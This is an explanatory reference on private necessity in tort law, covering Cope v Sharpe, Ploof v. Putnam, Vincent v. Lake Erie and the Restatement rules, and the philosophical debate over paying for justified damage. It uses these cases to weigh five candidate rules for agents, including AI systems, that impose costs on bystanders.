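# What private necessity doctrine suggests about agents imposing costs on bystanders

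## The question, the legal terms and five possible rules

Private necessity is a defence in the law of England, Canada and the United States. A person who has used or damaged someone else's property can raise it if he did so to protect one person, or a few, from serious harm, including loss of property. Usually the defendant was protecting himself or his own belongings, but sometimes he was acting for somebody else. In *Cope v Sharpe (No 2)*, which the English Court of Appeal decided in 1912, a fire was burning on Cope's land and might have reached land where Sharpe's employer had shooting rights. Sharpe burned some of Cope's heather to stop the fire from spreading there, and Cope sued him for trespass.

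The case raises two questions. May a servant burn a landowner's heather to save his employer's shooting? And should the servant, the employer or the landowner bear the loss?

The jury found that the burning had turned out to be unnecessary but was reasonable at the time. Lord Justice Buckley held that this was enough to permit it. His test was whether there was "real and imminent danger" to the employer's property, and whether Sharpe did what a reasonable man would properly do to meet it. Lord Justice Kennedy added that nobody can justify a trespass merely by showing that he meant well and believed in a danger that did not exist. Sharpe won, and Cope had no claim to payment because English courts treat private necessity as a complete defence, as Sussmann (1967) points out in *The Defence of Private Necessity and the Problem of Compensation*. Under that rule, a defendant whose act is found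 lawful owes no compensation.

Sharpe was an agent, meaning a person or AI system that acts on behalf of another. The principal is the one the agent acts for, in this case Sharpe's employer. A bystander is a person who did not cause the danger, join the undertaking or agree to bear its costs, which is roughly Cope's position.

### Permission and payment

Cope's claim was in tort, the law of civil wrongs. Trespass on land and careless driving that injures someone are both torts. The injured person brings the claim, and the usual remedy is damages, which is money to compensate for the loss. Criminal law covers wrongs that the state prosecutes and punishes, and a conviction may not bring the victim any money. An act such as theft can be both a tort and a crime, and defendants plead necessity in both kinds of case.

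A privilege is a legal permission to do what would otherwise be a civil wrong. Cohan (2007), in *Private and Public Necessity and the Violation of Property Rights*, describes a Massachusetts case decided in 1962. A large dog chased a girl walking home from school. She escaped across a field behind a man's house, where his own dog attacked her. State law made owners pay for injuries caused by their dogs unless the injured person was trespassing, and the man argued that the girl was. The court held that necessity gave her a privilege to be on his land, so she could recover damages.

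In American law the privilege is usually incomplete, which means that a person may act but must pay for the damage done. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American tort law that judges often follow, gives the example of a pharmacist who refuses to sell the only available bottle of a medicine to someone who will die without it. The customer may take the bottle but then owes the pharmacist its value. The law professor Francis Bohlen worked out the parts of this privilege in a 1926 article. As Sussmann reports them, the owner loses the right to resist, and the intruder owes nothing for a harmless entry but must pay for any material harm. The leading case is *Vincent v. Lake Erie* (1910), about a ship that its crew kept tied to a dock in a storm.

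The *Restatement* also covers people in Sharpe's position. Someone may enter land to protect a third person or that person's property, but not if he knows that the third person does not want him to. An agent therefore cannot claim necessity for help that the principal has declined. The duty to pay does not apply if the owner of the damaged land caused the threat through his own wrongdoing or carelessness, and so is not a bystander.

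Lawyers and philosophers also distinguish a justification from an excuse. A justified act was permissible, while an excused act was wrong but the actor is not to blame for it. Writers on necessity have described it in both ways, and Cohan quotes one of each. Glanville Williams holds that some acts that would otherwise be wrong are "rendered rightful by a good purpose", while A. J. Ashworth calls the doctrine "a concession to human weakness" under extreme pressure. Ashworth's description suits a drowning man better than an agent. As far as the judgments show, Sharpe was in no danger himself, so it is hard to see what weakness the court would have been conceding to. If his act was acceptable, it must be because burning the heather was permissible.

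A matching distinction separates infringing a right, which means acting against it, from violating a right, which means acting against it without justification. On the Court of Appeal's view, then, Sharpe infringed Cope's right to his land but did not violate it.

Necessity also depends on proportionality, meaning that the harm averted must outweigh the harm done, by a margin that differs between legal systems. In the common law the margin can be very thin. Sussmann writes of preventing a "substantially equal or greater harm", and Cohan of protecting an interest worth at least as much as the one invaded, so under either version it might be enough for the two to be equal. In 1953 Mr Justice Devlin heard a claim about a tanker whose master had discharged oil in a storm to save the ship and crew, fouling the plaintiff's foreshore. Devlin doubted that a court could be asked whether a man may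 do £5,000 of damage to a third party to save £10,000 worth of his own property. He treated saving life differently, because lives and property belong to different scales of value. He was also unwilling to hold, without more thought, that someone who damages another's property only to save his own owes nothing. English law on payment is therefore a little less settled than Cope's defeat would suggest.

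### Public necessity and self-defence

Public necessity is the corresponding defence for acts that protect the community at large. In *Monsanto Plc v Tilly & Ors* (1999), an England and Wales Court of Appeal case about campaigners who pulled up genetically modified crops, Lord Justice Stuart-Smith quoted a speech in which Lord Goff described both defences. Goff's example of public necessity was the destruction of a house to stop a catastrophic fire, as happened in London in 1666. His example of private necessity was a man entering his neighbour's land to keep a fire from spreading to his own. A private individual can use either defence, and the difference is whom the act protects. The defences also differ on compensation, at least in the United States. Cohan says that the general rule there is that public necessity requires no compensation, with numerous exceptions, while private necessity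 requires it in most cases.

Goff described another group of cases, where someone acts to help a person who has not consented, for instance by dragging him out of the path of a car. Lawyers sometimes call the rescuer an "agent of necessity". These cases are easier because the rescuer interferes only with the rights of the person he is trying to help, and no bystander is involved.

Self-defence differs from necessity because the person harmed is the attacker, who is the source of the threat. *Cases on the Law of Torts* (Bohlen, 1915) reprints *Germolus v. Sausser*, a 1901 Minnesota decision. The court stated that, in civil and criminal cases alike, a person may use only as much force against imminent injury as reasonably appears necessary. The defendant said that the plaintiff had hit him with a whip, and that he had pulled it away and struck back with it. He lost even on his own account,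 because the plaintiff no longer had the whip when the defendant knocked him down.

Necessity has similar limits on timing and the amount of harm. But self-defence is easy to accept because the injured person brought the injury on himself, and Cope had attacked nobody. Any justification for burning his heather has to come from the danger to someone else's property, and that is a lot to ask of a man who stood to gain nothing from the burning.

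A person defending himself may hit a bystander by accident. In *Morris v. Platt*, an 1864 Connecticut case in the same casebook, the defendant claimed to have fired a pistol at people who were attacking him, and the plaintiff, whom he wounded, claimed to have been a bystander. The trial judge told the jury that a man who lawfully defends himself is liable for every accidental injury to third persons. The higher court disagreed, holding that he was not liable for an accident that involved no negligence or folly on his part. That reasoning gives little help to someone who pleads necessity, because in necessity cases, as Sussmann notes, the injury to the innocent person was either intended or highly probable. Sharpe, for example, burned the heather deliberately.

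### Liability when one person acts for another

In ordinary tort law, an agent who damages a bystander's property is not excused because he acted for his principal. A Georgia statute dating from 1863, which still appeared in Justia's *2020 Georgia Code* (2020), makes every agent responsible for "his own tortious act, whether acting by command of his principal or not". In an example from Business Law Today, someone who carelessly causes a car accident while driving on company business is personally liable to the injured person, whether or not the company is also liable.

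The company will often be liable. According to Open Casebook's *Tort Liability* (2025), a teaching text, a principal is liable for a tort that he authorised beforehand or approved afterwards, for example if he hired someone to fight a third person. An employer's liability is wider. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), it covers torts that employees commit within the scope of their employment, even if the employer did not order them. Under the same rules, an agent must follow the principal's instructions only if they are lawful.

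An agent is normally liable for his own torts, and the principal may be liable too. It is less clear how this rule applies to damage done under an incomplete privilege, because the person who did the damage was entitled to do it. Lawyers dispute whether the agent or the principal must finally pay.

An AI system fits these rules only in part. The American Law Institute defines agency as a relationship between persons, and current law does not treat an AI system as a legal person. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, observe that human agents who misbehave can face financial and even criminal penalties, while software agents cannot. Liability for the damage therefore falls on people and companies, such as the user who gave the instruction or the firm that supplied the system. Riedl and Desai also think computer science has given too little attention to third parties, by which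 they mostly mean sellers and other trading partners who, unlike bystanders, chose to do business.

If a rule for AI systems includes payment, the money therefore has to come from a person or a company. The system can help, for example by recording the damage and telling the owner about it.

### Five candidate rules

What should an agent do when the principal can avoid a loss only at a bystander's expense? The five rules below were written for this reference and do not come from any court or code, although some stay close to existing law. The last column applies each rule to Sharpe.

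| Rule | Formulation | Sharpe and the heather |
|---|---|---|
| Consent-only rule | Never burden a bystander who has not agreed. | He leaves the heather alone unless Cope agrees. |
| Net-benefit rule | Burden a bystander whenever total gains exceed total losses. | He burns it if that saves more than the heather is worth. Cope may get nothing. |
| Take-and-pay rule | Burden a bystander for any purpose, provided that someone pays for the loss. | He may burn it even when there is no fire, say to improve the shooting, as long as Cope gets its value. |
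| Necessity-and-pay rule | Burden a bystander only to avert serious imminent harm, by the least harmful means and in proportion, and see that someone pays for the loss. | He burns no more than he needs to stop the fire, and only if the threatened loss is serious and outweighs the damage. Cope gets the value of the heather. |
| Obedience rule | Do what the principal instructs and leave any liability to the principal. | He burns it if his employer tells him to. |

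The consent-only rule is attractive because an agent can't get around it by convincing himself that there is an emergency. Judges have worried about this. In a 1971 case about homeless squatters, Lord Justice Edmund Davies warned that necessity "can very easily become simply a mask for anarchy". The England and Wales Court of Appeal later quoted the case at length in the Monsanto case.

The net-benefit rule appeals to anyone who thinks a small loss is better than a large one, whoever suffers it. Williams's example, in Cohan, is a dike about to burst and destroy a town. Someone can breach it at another point, where the water will drown one or two people. Utilitarianism, which judges acts by their total good and bad effects, would justify the breach.

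The take-and-pay rule leaves the bystander no poorer, at least where money can replace what he lost, and nobody has to argue about whether the emergency was grave enough. The necessity-and-pay rule is the closest of the five to the American *Restatement*. It lets the dying customer take the medicine but requires him to compensate the pharmacist.

The obedience rule is appealing for practical reasons. The principal often knows relevant things that the agent does not, and usually has more money to pay for the damage. An employee who reconsidered every instruction on moral grounds would also be of limited use.

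The cases in the following sections test all five, starting with two boats, two docks and two storms.

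## A ship held at a dock in a storm: Ploof v. Putnam and Vincent v. Lake Erie

According to Sylvester Ploof, he was sailing a loaded sloop on Lake Champlain with his wife and two children in November 1904 when a violent storm came up. He tied the boat to the dock on Henry Putnam's island, and Putnam's servant untied it. The storm drove the sloop ashore and wrecked it, throwing the family into the lake and injuring them. In *Ploof v. Putnam* (1908), the Vermont Supreme Court had to assume this account was true because Putnam had filed a demurrer, an objection that a claim fails in law even if all the facts it alleges are true.

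Putnam lost. Justice Munson held that Ploof was not a trespasser, because necessity justified the mooring. That protected Ploof from a lawsuit and also meant that Putnam had no right to turn the sloop away while the storm lasted, so Ploof could sue him for doing it.

Munson relied on older cases. Under these, a traveller who finds the highway suddenly blocked may cross the land beside it. A Massachusetts court found no trespass when a man went onto someone else's beach to save a stranded boat for its owner. Some of the cases involved only goods, but Munson said the doctrine applied "with special force" to human life, and Ploof had his family aboard. The decision is therefore a limited guide to cases about an empty boat.

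Putnam also objected that Ploof had not ruled out tying up just as safely to a natural object, presumably a tree or a rock. Munson answered that Ploof had said he was compelled to use the dock, and that he did not have to give the details until the evidence stage.

Putnam was far from the island when his caretaker, Albert Williams, untied the sloop over Ploof's protests. Vogel (2001), in *Cases in Context*, describes Putnam as a millionaire living in New York who had not visited for seven years. The Ploofs were poor, lived on their boat and carried firewood for a living. The owners of summer houses called them pirates and suspected them of stealing, and Vogel thinks this is why Williams cast them off. If so, he was an agent doing roughly what a caretaker is employed to do, protecting his principal's property from people he took for thieves.

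A jury awarded Ploof $650 in 1909, and Putnam appealed again. The Vermont Supreme Court upheld the verdict in *Ploof v. Putnam* (1910). Putnam was liable if Williams had cast off the rope meaning to do his duty as caretaker, but not if he did it "only to serve some purpose of his own". The obedience rule seems inadequate here, because an agent who does what he thinks his principal wants can still wrong somebody, and holding the principal liable does not undo the damage.

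The consent-only rule also works badly. Under it, Ploof would have needed permission to moor from Putnam, who was in New York, or from Putnam's caretaker, who was untying the boat.

### The steamship at Duluth

Nobody claimed that the sloop had damaged Putnam's dock, so the Vermont judges did not have to decide who would pay for such damage. The Minnesota Supreme Court faced that question in *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Company* (1910). Dock owners had sued a shipowner for $1,200, claiming that it had carelessly kept its vessel tied to their dock. The ship, the Reynolds, had come to Duluth in November 1905 to unload cargo. When the crew finished at about ten at night, the wind was blowing at 50 miles an hour and still rising. They signalled for a tug, but none could come, so they kept the ship tied up. Whenever a line broke or wore, they replaced it, sometimes with a larger one. The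 waves kept lifting the ship and throwing her against the dock. The jury put the damage at $500.

Justice O'Brien, writing for the Minnesota Supreme Court, found no fault in the master's conduct, because leaving the dock would have been very unwise. One witness thought the crew could have hauled the ship into a slip, and that at worst it would have ended up on soft mud, but O'Brien did not expect sailors in a storm to try every possible experiment.

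The shipowner still had to pay the $500. O'Brien accepted that it would have owed nothing if the storm had disabled the ship and thrown her against the dock, or if the lines had parted without negligence and she had hit a different dock. But her crew had "deliberately and by their direct efforts" held her where she did the damage, and so had saved the ship at the dock owner's expense. He compared this to taking a valuable cable lying on the dock. The cable's owner could recover its value, however good the reason for taking it.

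O'Brien added that Ploof would have had to pay if his sloop had stayed and damaged Putnam's dock. That remark was not part of the holding, and older authority on property sacrificed to save life suggests that Ploof would not have had to pay.

Justice Lewis dissented, joined by Justice Jaggard. Lewis thought the damage was an inevitable accident, because the ship was lawfully at the dock and the master could not safely have taken her away. He thought the majority's reasoning implied that the shipowner would not have been liable if the first set of lines had held, or if the master had used stronger ones from the start. Lewis argued that the master could not have foreseen such a storm, so his employer should not have to pay because he had not prepared for it. He also argued that anyone who builds a dock out to navigable water and contracts with shipowners to use it accepts the risk of this kind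 of storm damage.

The last argument is a good one, but it applies only to people who do business with the ship. The Duluth dock owners had dealings with the shipowner and could have bargained in advance over storm damage, so they were not bystanders in the full sense, as Putnam was. Sussmann similarly says that the owner of a private wharf where a ship is forced to tie up would have a stronger claim to payment than a commercial wharf owner. One could agree with Lewis about Duluth and still think that Ploof would have owed Putnam for a broken dock.

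### The general rules drawn from the two cases

*Ploof* and *Vincent* supplied the main illustrations for section 197 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, which deals with land. Its elements are these:

- A person may "enter or remain" on land in someone else's possession. Ploof entered without permission, while the Reynolds was there by arrangement and stayed on after unloading.
- Doing so must be necessary, or must reasonably appear to be. A reasonable mistake is therefore enough, as it was for Sharpe and the heather.
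- The purpose must be to prevent serious harm to a person, land or movable property.
- Someone who enters to help another person must have no reason to know that the help is unwelcome.
- If he enters for his own benefit or a third person's, he must pay for any harm he does to the possessor's interests in the land, unless the possessor was to blame for the threat.

Someone who acts for the possessor's benefit has no duty to pay. *The Doctrine of Incomplete Privilege* (Dumont 1967) points out that the privilege is complete in that case.

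The drafters' comments go further than either case. They allow a person to break down a fence and sometimes, with a stronger reason, to enter a house. For example, a man may be justified in breaking a fence to reach his dog drowning in a pond, but not in breaking into a house because the dog is temporarily shut inside. The comments also allow reasonable force against an owner who resists, though the drafters admitted that they had no direct authority for this. Christie (2006), in *The Unwarranted Conclusions Drawn From Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co*, finds it hard to imagine a court approving force against a homeowner at his own door.

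Section 197 is still in use, but jurors may hear only the part that makes the entry lawful. The Judicial Council of California's standard instruction on necessity, *CACI No. 2005. Affirmative Defense* (2024), describes a defendant who claims not to be responsible for the plaintiff's harm because the entry was lawful. The duty to pay for damage appears only in the notes below the instruction, where the Council quotes section 197 in full.

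Section 263 sets the matching rule for chattels, movable things such as a cable or a coat. A person may take, use or destroy someone else's chattel if doing so is, or he reasonably believes it is, "reasonable and necessary" to protect a person or property from serious harm. He must then pay for the harm, unless he acted for the benefit of the chattel's owner. "Reasonable" implies proportionality, so according to the comments, someone whose own chattel is worth little may not be entitled to destroy a far more valuable one to save it.

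The section on chattels has weaker foundations than the rule about land. The first *Restatement*, published in 1934, allowed the use of another's chattel only to prevent death or serious bodily harm. The second, in 1965, extended the privilege to the protection of property. Its drafters conceded that there was "scarcely any authority" for the section, and argued by analogy from the rule about land. The analogy is not very close, because a ship can shelter at a dock and leave most of it intact, while burning a chair for warmth uses it up.

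### What the duty to pay changes

Suppose a ship is worth $50,000. If the master casts off in a storm, he has a 20 per cent chance of losing the ship, and the dock is unharmed. If he stays, the ship is safe but does $500 of damage to the dock. These figures are invented and leave out any danger to the crew.

Casting off has an expected cost of 20 per cent of $50,000, or $10,000, while staying costs $500. The master should stay, and he will do so whether or not his employer has to pay for the damage to the dock. The duty to pay only determines whether the employer or the dock owner bears the $500.

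Now suppose the storm is milder, and the chance of losing the ship if it casts off is 0.6 per cent. Staying then saves the shipowner an expected $300 but still costs the dock owner $500.

| Storm | Master's choice | Shipowner's expected loss | Dock owner's loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Cast off | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| Severe | Stay, no duty to pay | $0 | $500 | $500 |
| Severe | Stay, duty to pay | $500 | $0 | $500 |
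| Mild | Cast off | $300 | $0 | $300 |
| Mild | Stay, no duty to pay | $0 | $500 | $500 |
| Mild | Stay, duty to pay | $500 | $0 | $500 |

If there is no duty to pay, a master who cares only about his employer's money will stay at the dock in the mild storm, because staying costs the employer nothing. The two owners together are then $200 worse off than if he had cast off. With a duty to pay, he compares the $500 cost of staying with the $300 cost of leaving, and leaves. The duty turns the dock owner's loss into a loss for the employer, which a loyal agent will try to avoid even if he doesn't care about the dock owner.

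The privilege itself ought to forbid staying in the mild storm, since staying does more harm than it averts. But a judge would have to work out the odds afterwards, and the master can judge them better at the time. *R. C. Vincent and Another v. Lake Erie Transportation Company*, a teaching note on the case, defends the result on the ground that the crew could weigh the alternatives better than the dock owners could.

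The example also bears on an old argument against making people pay when they were not at fault. The jurist J. W. Salmond, whom Dumont quotes, wrote that compensation for accidental harm moves a loss from one person to another without reducing it. That is true in the severe storm, but in the mild one the prospect of paying changes the master's choice and reduces the total loss from $500 to $300.

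The effect depends on the dock owner getting paid. If he could recover his loss only half the time, the shipowner would expect to pay $250, and the master would stay at the dock in the mild storm after all. However, a dock owner who can always recover his losses has less reason to build a stronger dock or choose a safer berth for the ship. The shipowner's lawyers in *Vincent* argued that this was the wharf owner's job.

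Leaving the two owners to agree on a price is risky, because there is no other dock within reach and the ship is in danger while they talk. In the severe storm, the shipowner would pay up to $10,000 to stay, and the dock owner would lose only $500 by agreeing, so any price in between leaves both better off. But a dock owner who was free to refuse could ask for $9,900, which would leave the shipowner $100 better off and the dock owner with $9,400 after repairs. A shipowner who could not afford to lose the ship might pay even more than $10,000. If either owner held out too long, or if the dock owner was away and had left a caretaker in charge, there might be no deal and the ship might be wrecked.

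The incomplete privilege removes the dock owner's power to refuse and sets the price at the damage done. This is a reason to reject the consent-only rule in emergencies, but it gives less support to the take-and-pay rule, because when there is no storm the shipowner can ask for permission, go elsewhere or offer a better price. There is then no good reason to let him force a sale at $500.

### The Sir John Crosbie and River Wear

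Canadian judges refused payment in a case that looked very similar. In the Exchequer Court of Canada's *Munn and Company Limited v. The Motor Vessel Sir John Crosbie* (1966), a ship had been unloading coal at a wharf in Newfoundland when a gale blew up. The captain stayed at the wharf, but the wind changed direction and pressed the ship against it, causing damage that took $6,500 to repair. The trial judge found that the captain had not been negligent and dismissed the claim.

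The wharf owner's lawyers learned of *Vincent* from the published report of the trial, where an editor's note called the facts of the two cases "virtually identical". On appeal they argued that the captain had saved his ship at the wharf owner's expense.

The appeal judges did not think the facts were identical. The crew had put out extra lines while the wind was pushing the ship away from the wharf. Those lines did nothing to press her against it later, and nobody showed that the crew had renewed any lines once the wind began pushing her against the wharf. That left only the captain's decision not to move, which in the court's view was not in itself a trespass. The judges also held that the wharf owner had raised the argument too late. They added that, if they had to choose, they were inclined to agree with Lewis's dissent.

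So the wharf owner lost, but only that last remark conflicts with *Vincent*, and the judges said they did not need to decide the point. Sussmann notices another difference, which is that the captain believed trying to leave would probably damage the wharf as well as the ship. If he was right, casting off would not have saved the wharf, so it is hard to say he sacrificed it.

The Exchequer Court relied on *River Wear Commissioners v. Adamson*, which the House of Lords decided in 1877. According to Christie, a ship ran aground while trying to reach a dock in a violent storm. Rescuers took the crew off, and when the tide rose, the empty ship was driven against the dock and did more than £2,800 of damage. Lord Blackburn said that at common law the owner of damaged property beside a harbour must bear his own loss unless he can show that someone caused the damage wilfully or negligently.

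Christie thinks the Minnesota judges overlooked a decision on point, *River Wear*. But nobody was aboard the ship in that case or holding her against the dock. O'Brien said a shipowner would owe nothing if a storm threw a disabled ship against a dock, so he would presumably have reached the same result. Blackburn's rule also allows liability when someone does the damage on purpose, and O'Brien and Lewis disagreed about whether the crew of the Reynolds did so.

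### Did the case turn on the new lines?

Christie argues that readers have taken far too much from *Vincent*. He thinks the important fact was that the crew kept replacing the lines, and that the shipowner would rightly have owed nothing if the first set had held. He gives the example of a man who parks in a friend's driveway by the sea. A storm throws the car against the house, which stops it from being swept away. Christie asks whether the man should have to pay for the wall because it saved his car.

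O'Brien's words about "direct efforts" give this reading some support, and the Canadian judges read him in much the same way. But Lewis, not O'Brien, said that there would have been no liability if the original lines had held, and he was dissenting. The court's own summary of its ruling covers a master who "maintains her moorings" to save his ship, and it does not mention new lines. O'Brien also observed that the ship would have drifted away if the crew had cast off, which they could have done at any time in the night, whether the ropes were old or new.

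The replaced lines are good evidence that the crew chose to hold the ship in place, but other evidence could show the same choice. A second ship might have stronger ropes, and its crew might hear the dock breaking up and decide not to cast off. They would know as much as the first crew, and their employer would gain as much from the same damage to the dock. It would be odd to charge only one of the shipowners because their ropes differed in quality. Lewis noticed this and concluded that neither should pay, but one could as easily conclude that both should. The man with the car seems different because he may be asleep or miles away, though his case would be harder if he were standing at the window with his keys.

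### May anyone sacrifice another's property to save his own?

Christie's second, broader claim is that a private person has no privilege to destroy someone else's property merely to save his own. On his reading, the crew of the Reynolds damaged the dock intentionally, in the legal sense that they knew the damage was substantially certain, so it is no surprise that their employer had to pay.

He is right that American courts have given section 263 little support. He quotes the Louisiana Supreme Court's view, from a decision that the *Restatement*'s drafters had cited, that letting the owner of the more valuable property destroy the other's would "lead to great injustice". He also cites an 1881 California case in which the defendants had cut a levee, but the statement that the need to save their own property would not have justified them comes from two dissenting judges.

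The claim is too strong as a general statement about the law. Sharpe won his case although he was protecting only shooting rights. Section 904 of the German Civil Code, which Christie himself cites, requires an owner to put up with interference when it is necessary to avert a present danger and the threatened damage is disproportionately great compared with the damage to his property. The owner may then demand compensation.

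Christie agrees with O'Brien about the $500. They disagree about what the dock owners could have done during the night. If holding the ship there was a wrong, the dock owners were presumably free to cut the lines to protect their dock. If the crew had a privilege, cutting the lines would have made the dock owners liable for the wreck, as Putnam was. In the severe storm of the example, cutting them would save $500 and cost $10,000 on average. O'Brien praised the crew's seamanship and cited *Ploof* with approval, so he seems unlikely to have allowed the dock owners to cut the lines.

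Christie has a better objection. He imagines two people in a building, one with a Van Gogh and the other with a Bible that has been in the family for 350 years. Either object could be used to keep water off the other. If each owner may sacrifice the other's property to save his own, the privilege goes to whoever grabs the other's property first. Christie asks how private individuals can so casually be given the power of eminent domain, a government's power to take property for public use if it pays for it.

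That is a serious problem for the take-and-pay rule, and for a necessity rule that allows a person to act when the two losses are about equal. It is much less of a problem under the German standard, because two people cannot each face a loss far greater than the other's. At most one of them can have the privilege, and when the objects are as hard to compare as these, probably neither does. Christie mentions a German commentator who flatly rejects the idea that a man caught in the rain could seize someone's raincoat to save his own suede coat. A ship facing an expected loss of $10,000, against $500 of damage to a dock, has a much better case.

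## A hiker who breaks into a cabin: why justified damage might have to be paid for

An unexpected blizzard high in the mountains puts a hiker's life in danger. He finds an empty cabin, locked and boarded up for the winter. He smashes a window to get in and stays for three days, eating the owner's food and burning the furniture to keep warm. In *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*, Feinberg (1977) considers all of this justified, but he also thinks almost everyone would agree that the hiker owes the owner for the food, the window and the furniture.

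*Jules Coleman and Corrective Justice in Tort Law* (Simons, 1992) discusses an example from the legal philosopher Jules Coleman. Hal, a diabetic, urgently needs insulin and takes some of Carla's without her consent. Coleman holds that Hal was right to take it but must compensate her.

The two halves of that verdict seem to conflict, because people usually owe damages for doing something they should not have done. *Justification in Private Law* (Simons, 1996) gives the example of Christine, who drives cautiously, obeys every traffic rule and still causes an accident. American law does not make her pay. Hal and the hiker did nothing wrong either, so why should they have to pay?

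One reason for a duty to pay, as the mild storm at the dock showed, is that it discourages people from doing more harm than they prevent. But a man who is freezing to death will burn the chairs whether or not he has to pay for them, so if he owes the owner anything, it must be for some other reason.

### A right that outlasts the emergency

One answer uses the philosopher Judith Thomson's distinction between infringing a right and violating it. The hiker's need outweighs the owner's right to his furniture, but the owner still has that right, so the hiker infringes it without violating it. He pays because the furniture was the owner's. Feinberg compares the payment to settling a debt or returning something borrowed. Coleman takes the same view of Hal.

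An opponent can reply that the owner never had a right against people in the hiker's position. Stated in full, the right might be to keep everyone out of the cabin except those who would otherwise die, in which case the hiker has infringed nothing. Feinberg answers that most people do not understand property this way. The hiker would naturally want to thank the owner and say he was sorry about the damage, and he would owe compensation. If he had infringed no right, the owner might deserve sympathy or charity, but not compensation.

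Feinberg infers the right from the duty to pay. That is reasonable if everyone accepts the duty, but it doesn't explain why the duty exists. The thanks and the regret are separate evidence, though weaker, since people thank strangers for directions without owing them money.

Keating (2005), in *Property Right and Tortious Wrong in Vincent v. Lake Erie*, raises a different objection. He argues that necessity extinguishes the owner's right to exclude, so the duty to pay cannot rest on that right. *Ploof* supports him on the loss of the right to exclude. Simons mentions a possible reply for Coleman in a note. The right at stake may be a narrower one, that others not reduce the value of one's property for their own benefit. The cabin owner could then have a claim for the chairs even though he could not have kept the hiker out. This fits American law well, since an intruder who does no harm owes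 nothing. But the narrower right comes close to being a right to payment, which is what needed explaining.

Simons's own objection is that the theory would make too many people pay. If anyone who infringes a right to bodily safety owes compensation, then a careful driver who breaks a pedestrian's leg owes it too. Coleman could say that the pedestrian has only an interest in staying unhurt, not a right, and that the law protects this interest against careless drivers but not careful ones. But then he has to explain why traditional tort law allows a person mauled by a well-guarded wild animal to recover from its owner.

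Someone who burns down a house to make a firebreak and save a city infringes the homeowner's rights at least as seriously as the hiker infringes the cabin owner's. But Simons thinks the person who burns the house owes nothing, because he did not benefit at the homeowner's expense. If Simons is right, infringing a right is not enough to create a duty to compensate, and who benefits also seems to matter.

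### The gain at the owner's expense

The law of restitution deals with gains that people are not entitled to keep. If a bank pays money into the wrong account, the account holder has to give it back even though he did nothing wrong. On this view, the hiker gained at the owner's expense and should return what he gained. This would also explain why the person who made the firebreak owes nothing, if he gained no more than anyone else in the city.

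Keating's account of *Vincent* includes a version of this idea. Before the storm, most of the risk lay with the shipowner, whose ship was in danger. By holding the ship at the dock, the crew moved the cost of the storm to the dock owners, and the shipowner would be unjustly enriched if he didn't have to compensate them. Similarly, the risk from the blizzard lay with the hiker until he broke the window and moved some of the cost to the cabin's owner.

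His gain is harder to measure. Suppose the food, window and furniture were worth $800. The hiker used them to save his life, but nobody thinks he owes the owner the value of his life. If he owes $800, that amount is based on what the owner lost.

Simons makes a similar argument against Ernest Weinrib, a legal theorist who believes tort law should never make a person pay without fault. Weinrib therefore has to explain *Vincent* as a case of unjust enrichment, with the damage to the dock counting as the boat owner's gain. Simons finds it more plausible to treat the damage as a loss to the dock owner, which is what it appears to be.

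The restitution theory fits the insulin case better than the dock case. Hal used up the vial, so its price measures both what he received and what Carla lost. The food and firewood the hiker uses are like the insulin. The broken window is like the dock, because the owner lost a window that the hiker did not gain. It would be strange if the hiker owed for the firewood on one principle and for the window on another, or did not owe for the window at all.

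### Harm without repair

In 1959 the law professor Robert Keeton wrote of "conditional fault", which Simons explains as conduct that is acceptable only if the person gives assurance of payment. Keating's account of *Vincent* is similar, locating the wrong in saving the ship at the dock's expense without paying for the damage. On this view, the hiker may burn a chair, but he does wrong if he never pays for it.

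Keating's reason is fairness. A person who takes the benefits of an act should also bear its costs, and the owner should not have to suffer a loss simply because it benefits someone else. This explains how the hiker can owe payment even though he acted reasonably, since the only open question is who should bear the loss.

But Christine also benefited from her drive, and someone else bore the cost of the accident. Fairness of this kind seems to require her to pay too, unless her case differs from the hiker's. One possible difference is that drivers expose each other to similar risks and all gain from being allowed to drive, while the cabin owner got nothing from the hiker. Another is that Christine did not choose to hurt anyone, while the hiker deliberately burned the owner's chairs. Neither difference shows that careful drivers shouldn't have to pay, but together they make it possible to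 charge the hiker without charging everyone who causes an accident.

A more serious difficulty is what to say about people who have no money. If the wrong lies in harming without repairing, a penniless Hal wrongs Carla by staying alive. Simons avoids this conclusion by ranking the choices open to a person who might cause harm:

- He can refrain from acting.
- He can act and pay for the harm.
- He can act and not pay.

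Society would prefer that people not drive carelessly, even if they are willing to pay for any injuries, but it has no such objection to Hal taking the insulin and may well want him to take it and pay. The difference is clearest when the person cannot pay. A fireworks company that could not pay for its accidents should not be in business, so Simons thinks it does wrong by operating without insurance or some other guarantee. Hal, however, should take the insulin even if he can't pay for it.

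Simons therefore treats Hal as not at fault, even conditionally. Hal still has to pay if he can, because he took a private benefit at Carla's expense, but he does not have to show in advance that he has the money. Simons still uses Keeton's idea of conditional fault in *Self-Defense, Necessity, and the Duty to Compensate, in Law and Morality* (2018), where he argues that it helps make sense of a strict duty to compensate.

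Simons also thinks a dock owner might be entitled, despite *Ploof*, to send away a shipowner who says he cannot pay for any damage, but only if the shipowner had a duty to guarantee payment in advance. Some boat owners, most obviously the Ploofs, may be too poor to have that duty. A company that sends agents out to act for it is more like the fireworks business, because it has time to arrange insurance before anything goes wrong.

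### Leaving the loss where it fell

The law professor Stephen Sugarman thinks people in the hiker's position should not have to pay. In *Innocent trespass* (Sugarman, 2006), a message to a legal discussion group, he gives his own example of a hiker who breaks into a mountain cabin in a snowstorm and survives on the owner's food and firewood. He notes that the hiker is not strictly liable for the entry itself. Sugarman had argued against strict liability for the damage as well, in a 150-page article on necessity published shortly before.

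One defense of that position starts from the owner's duty to help. Bazargan's *Defensive Liability Without Culpability* (2016) describes a walker who has an accident in a remote area, is rapidly losing blood, and breaks into the only cabin nearby to bandage his wounds and call for help. Bazargan thinks the owner would have had a moral duty to let him use the bandages, since they cost little and the walker needed them badly. Feinberg, too, counts a right to be rescued from death as part of the right to life. If the owner would have had to hand over the bandages anyway, it seems a little odd for him to charge the walker for them.

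But someone who has a duty to hand something over may still be entitled to payment for it. The pharmacist in the *Restatement*'s example has to give up the medicine but can collect its price afterwards. The emergency explains why the owner has to help at once, but not why he should still be out of pocket a month later. Bazargan admits that it may be unfair to charge the walker, who did only what morality permitted, but thinks it would be more unfair to leave the cost with the owner.

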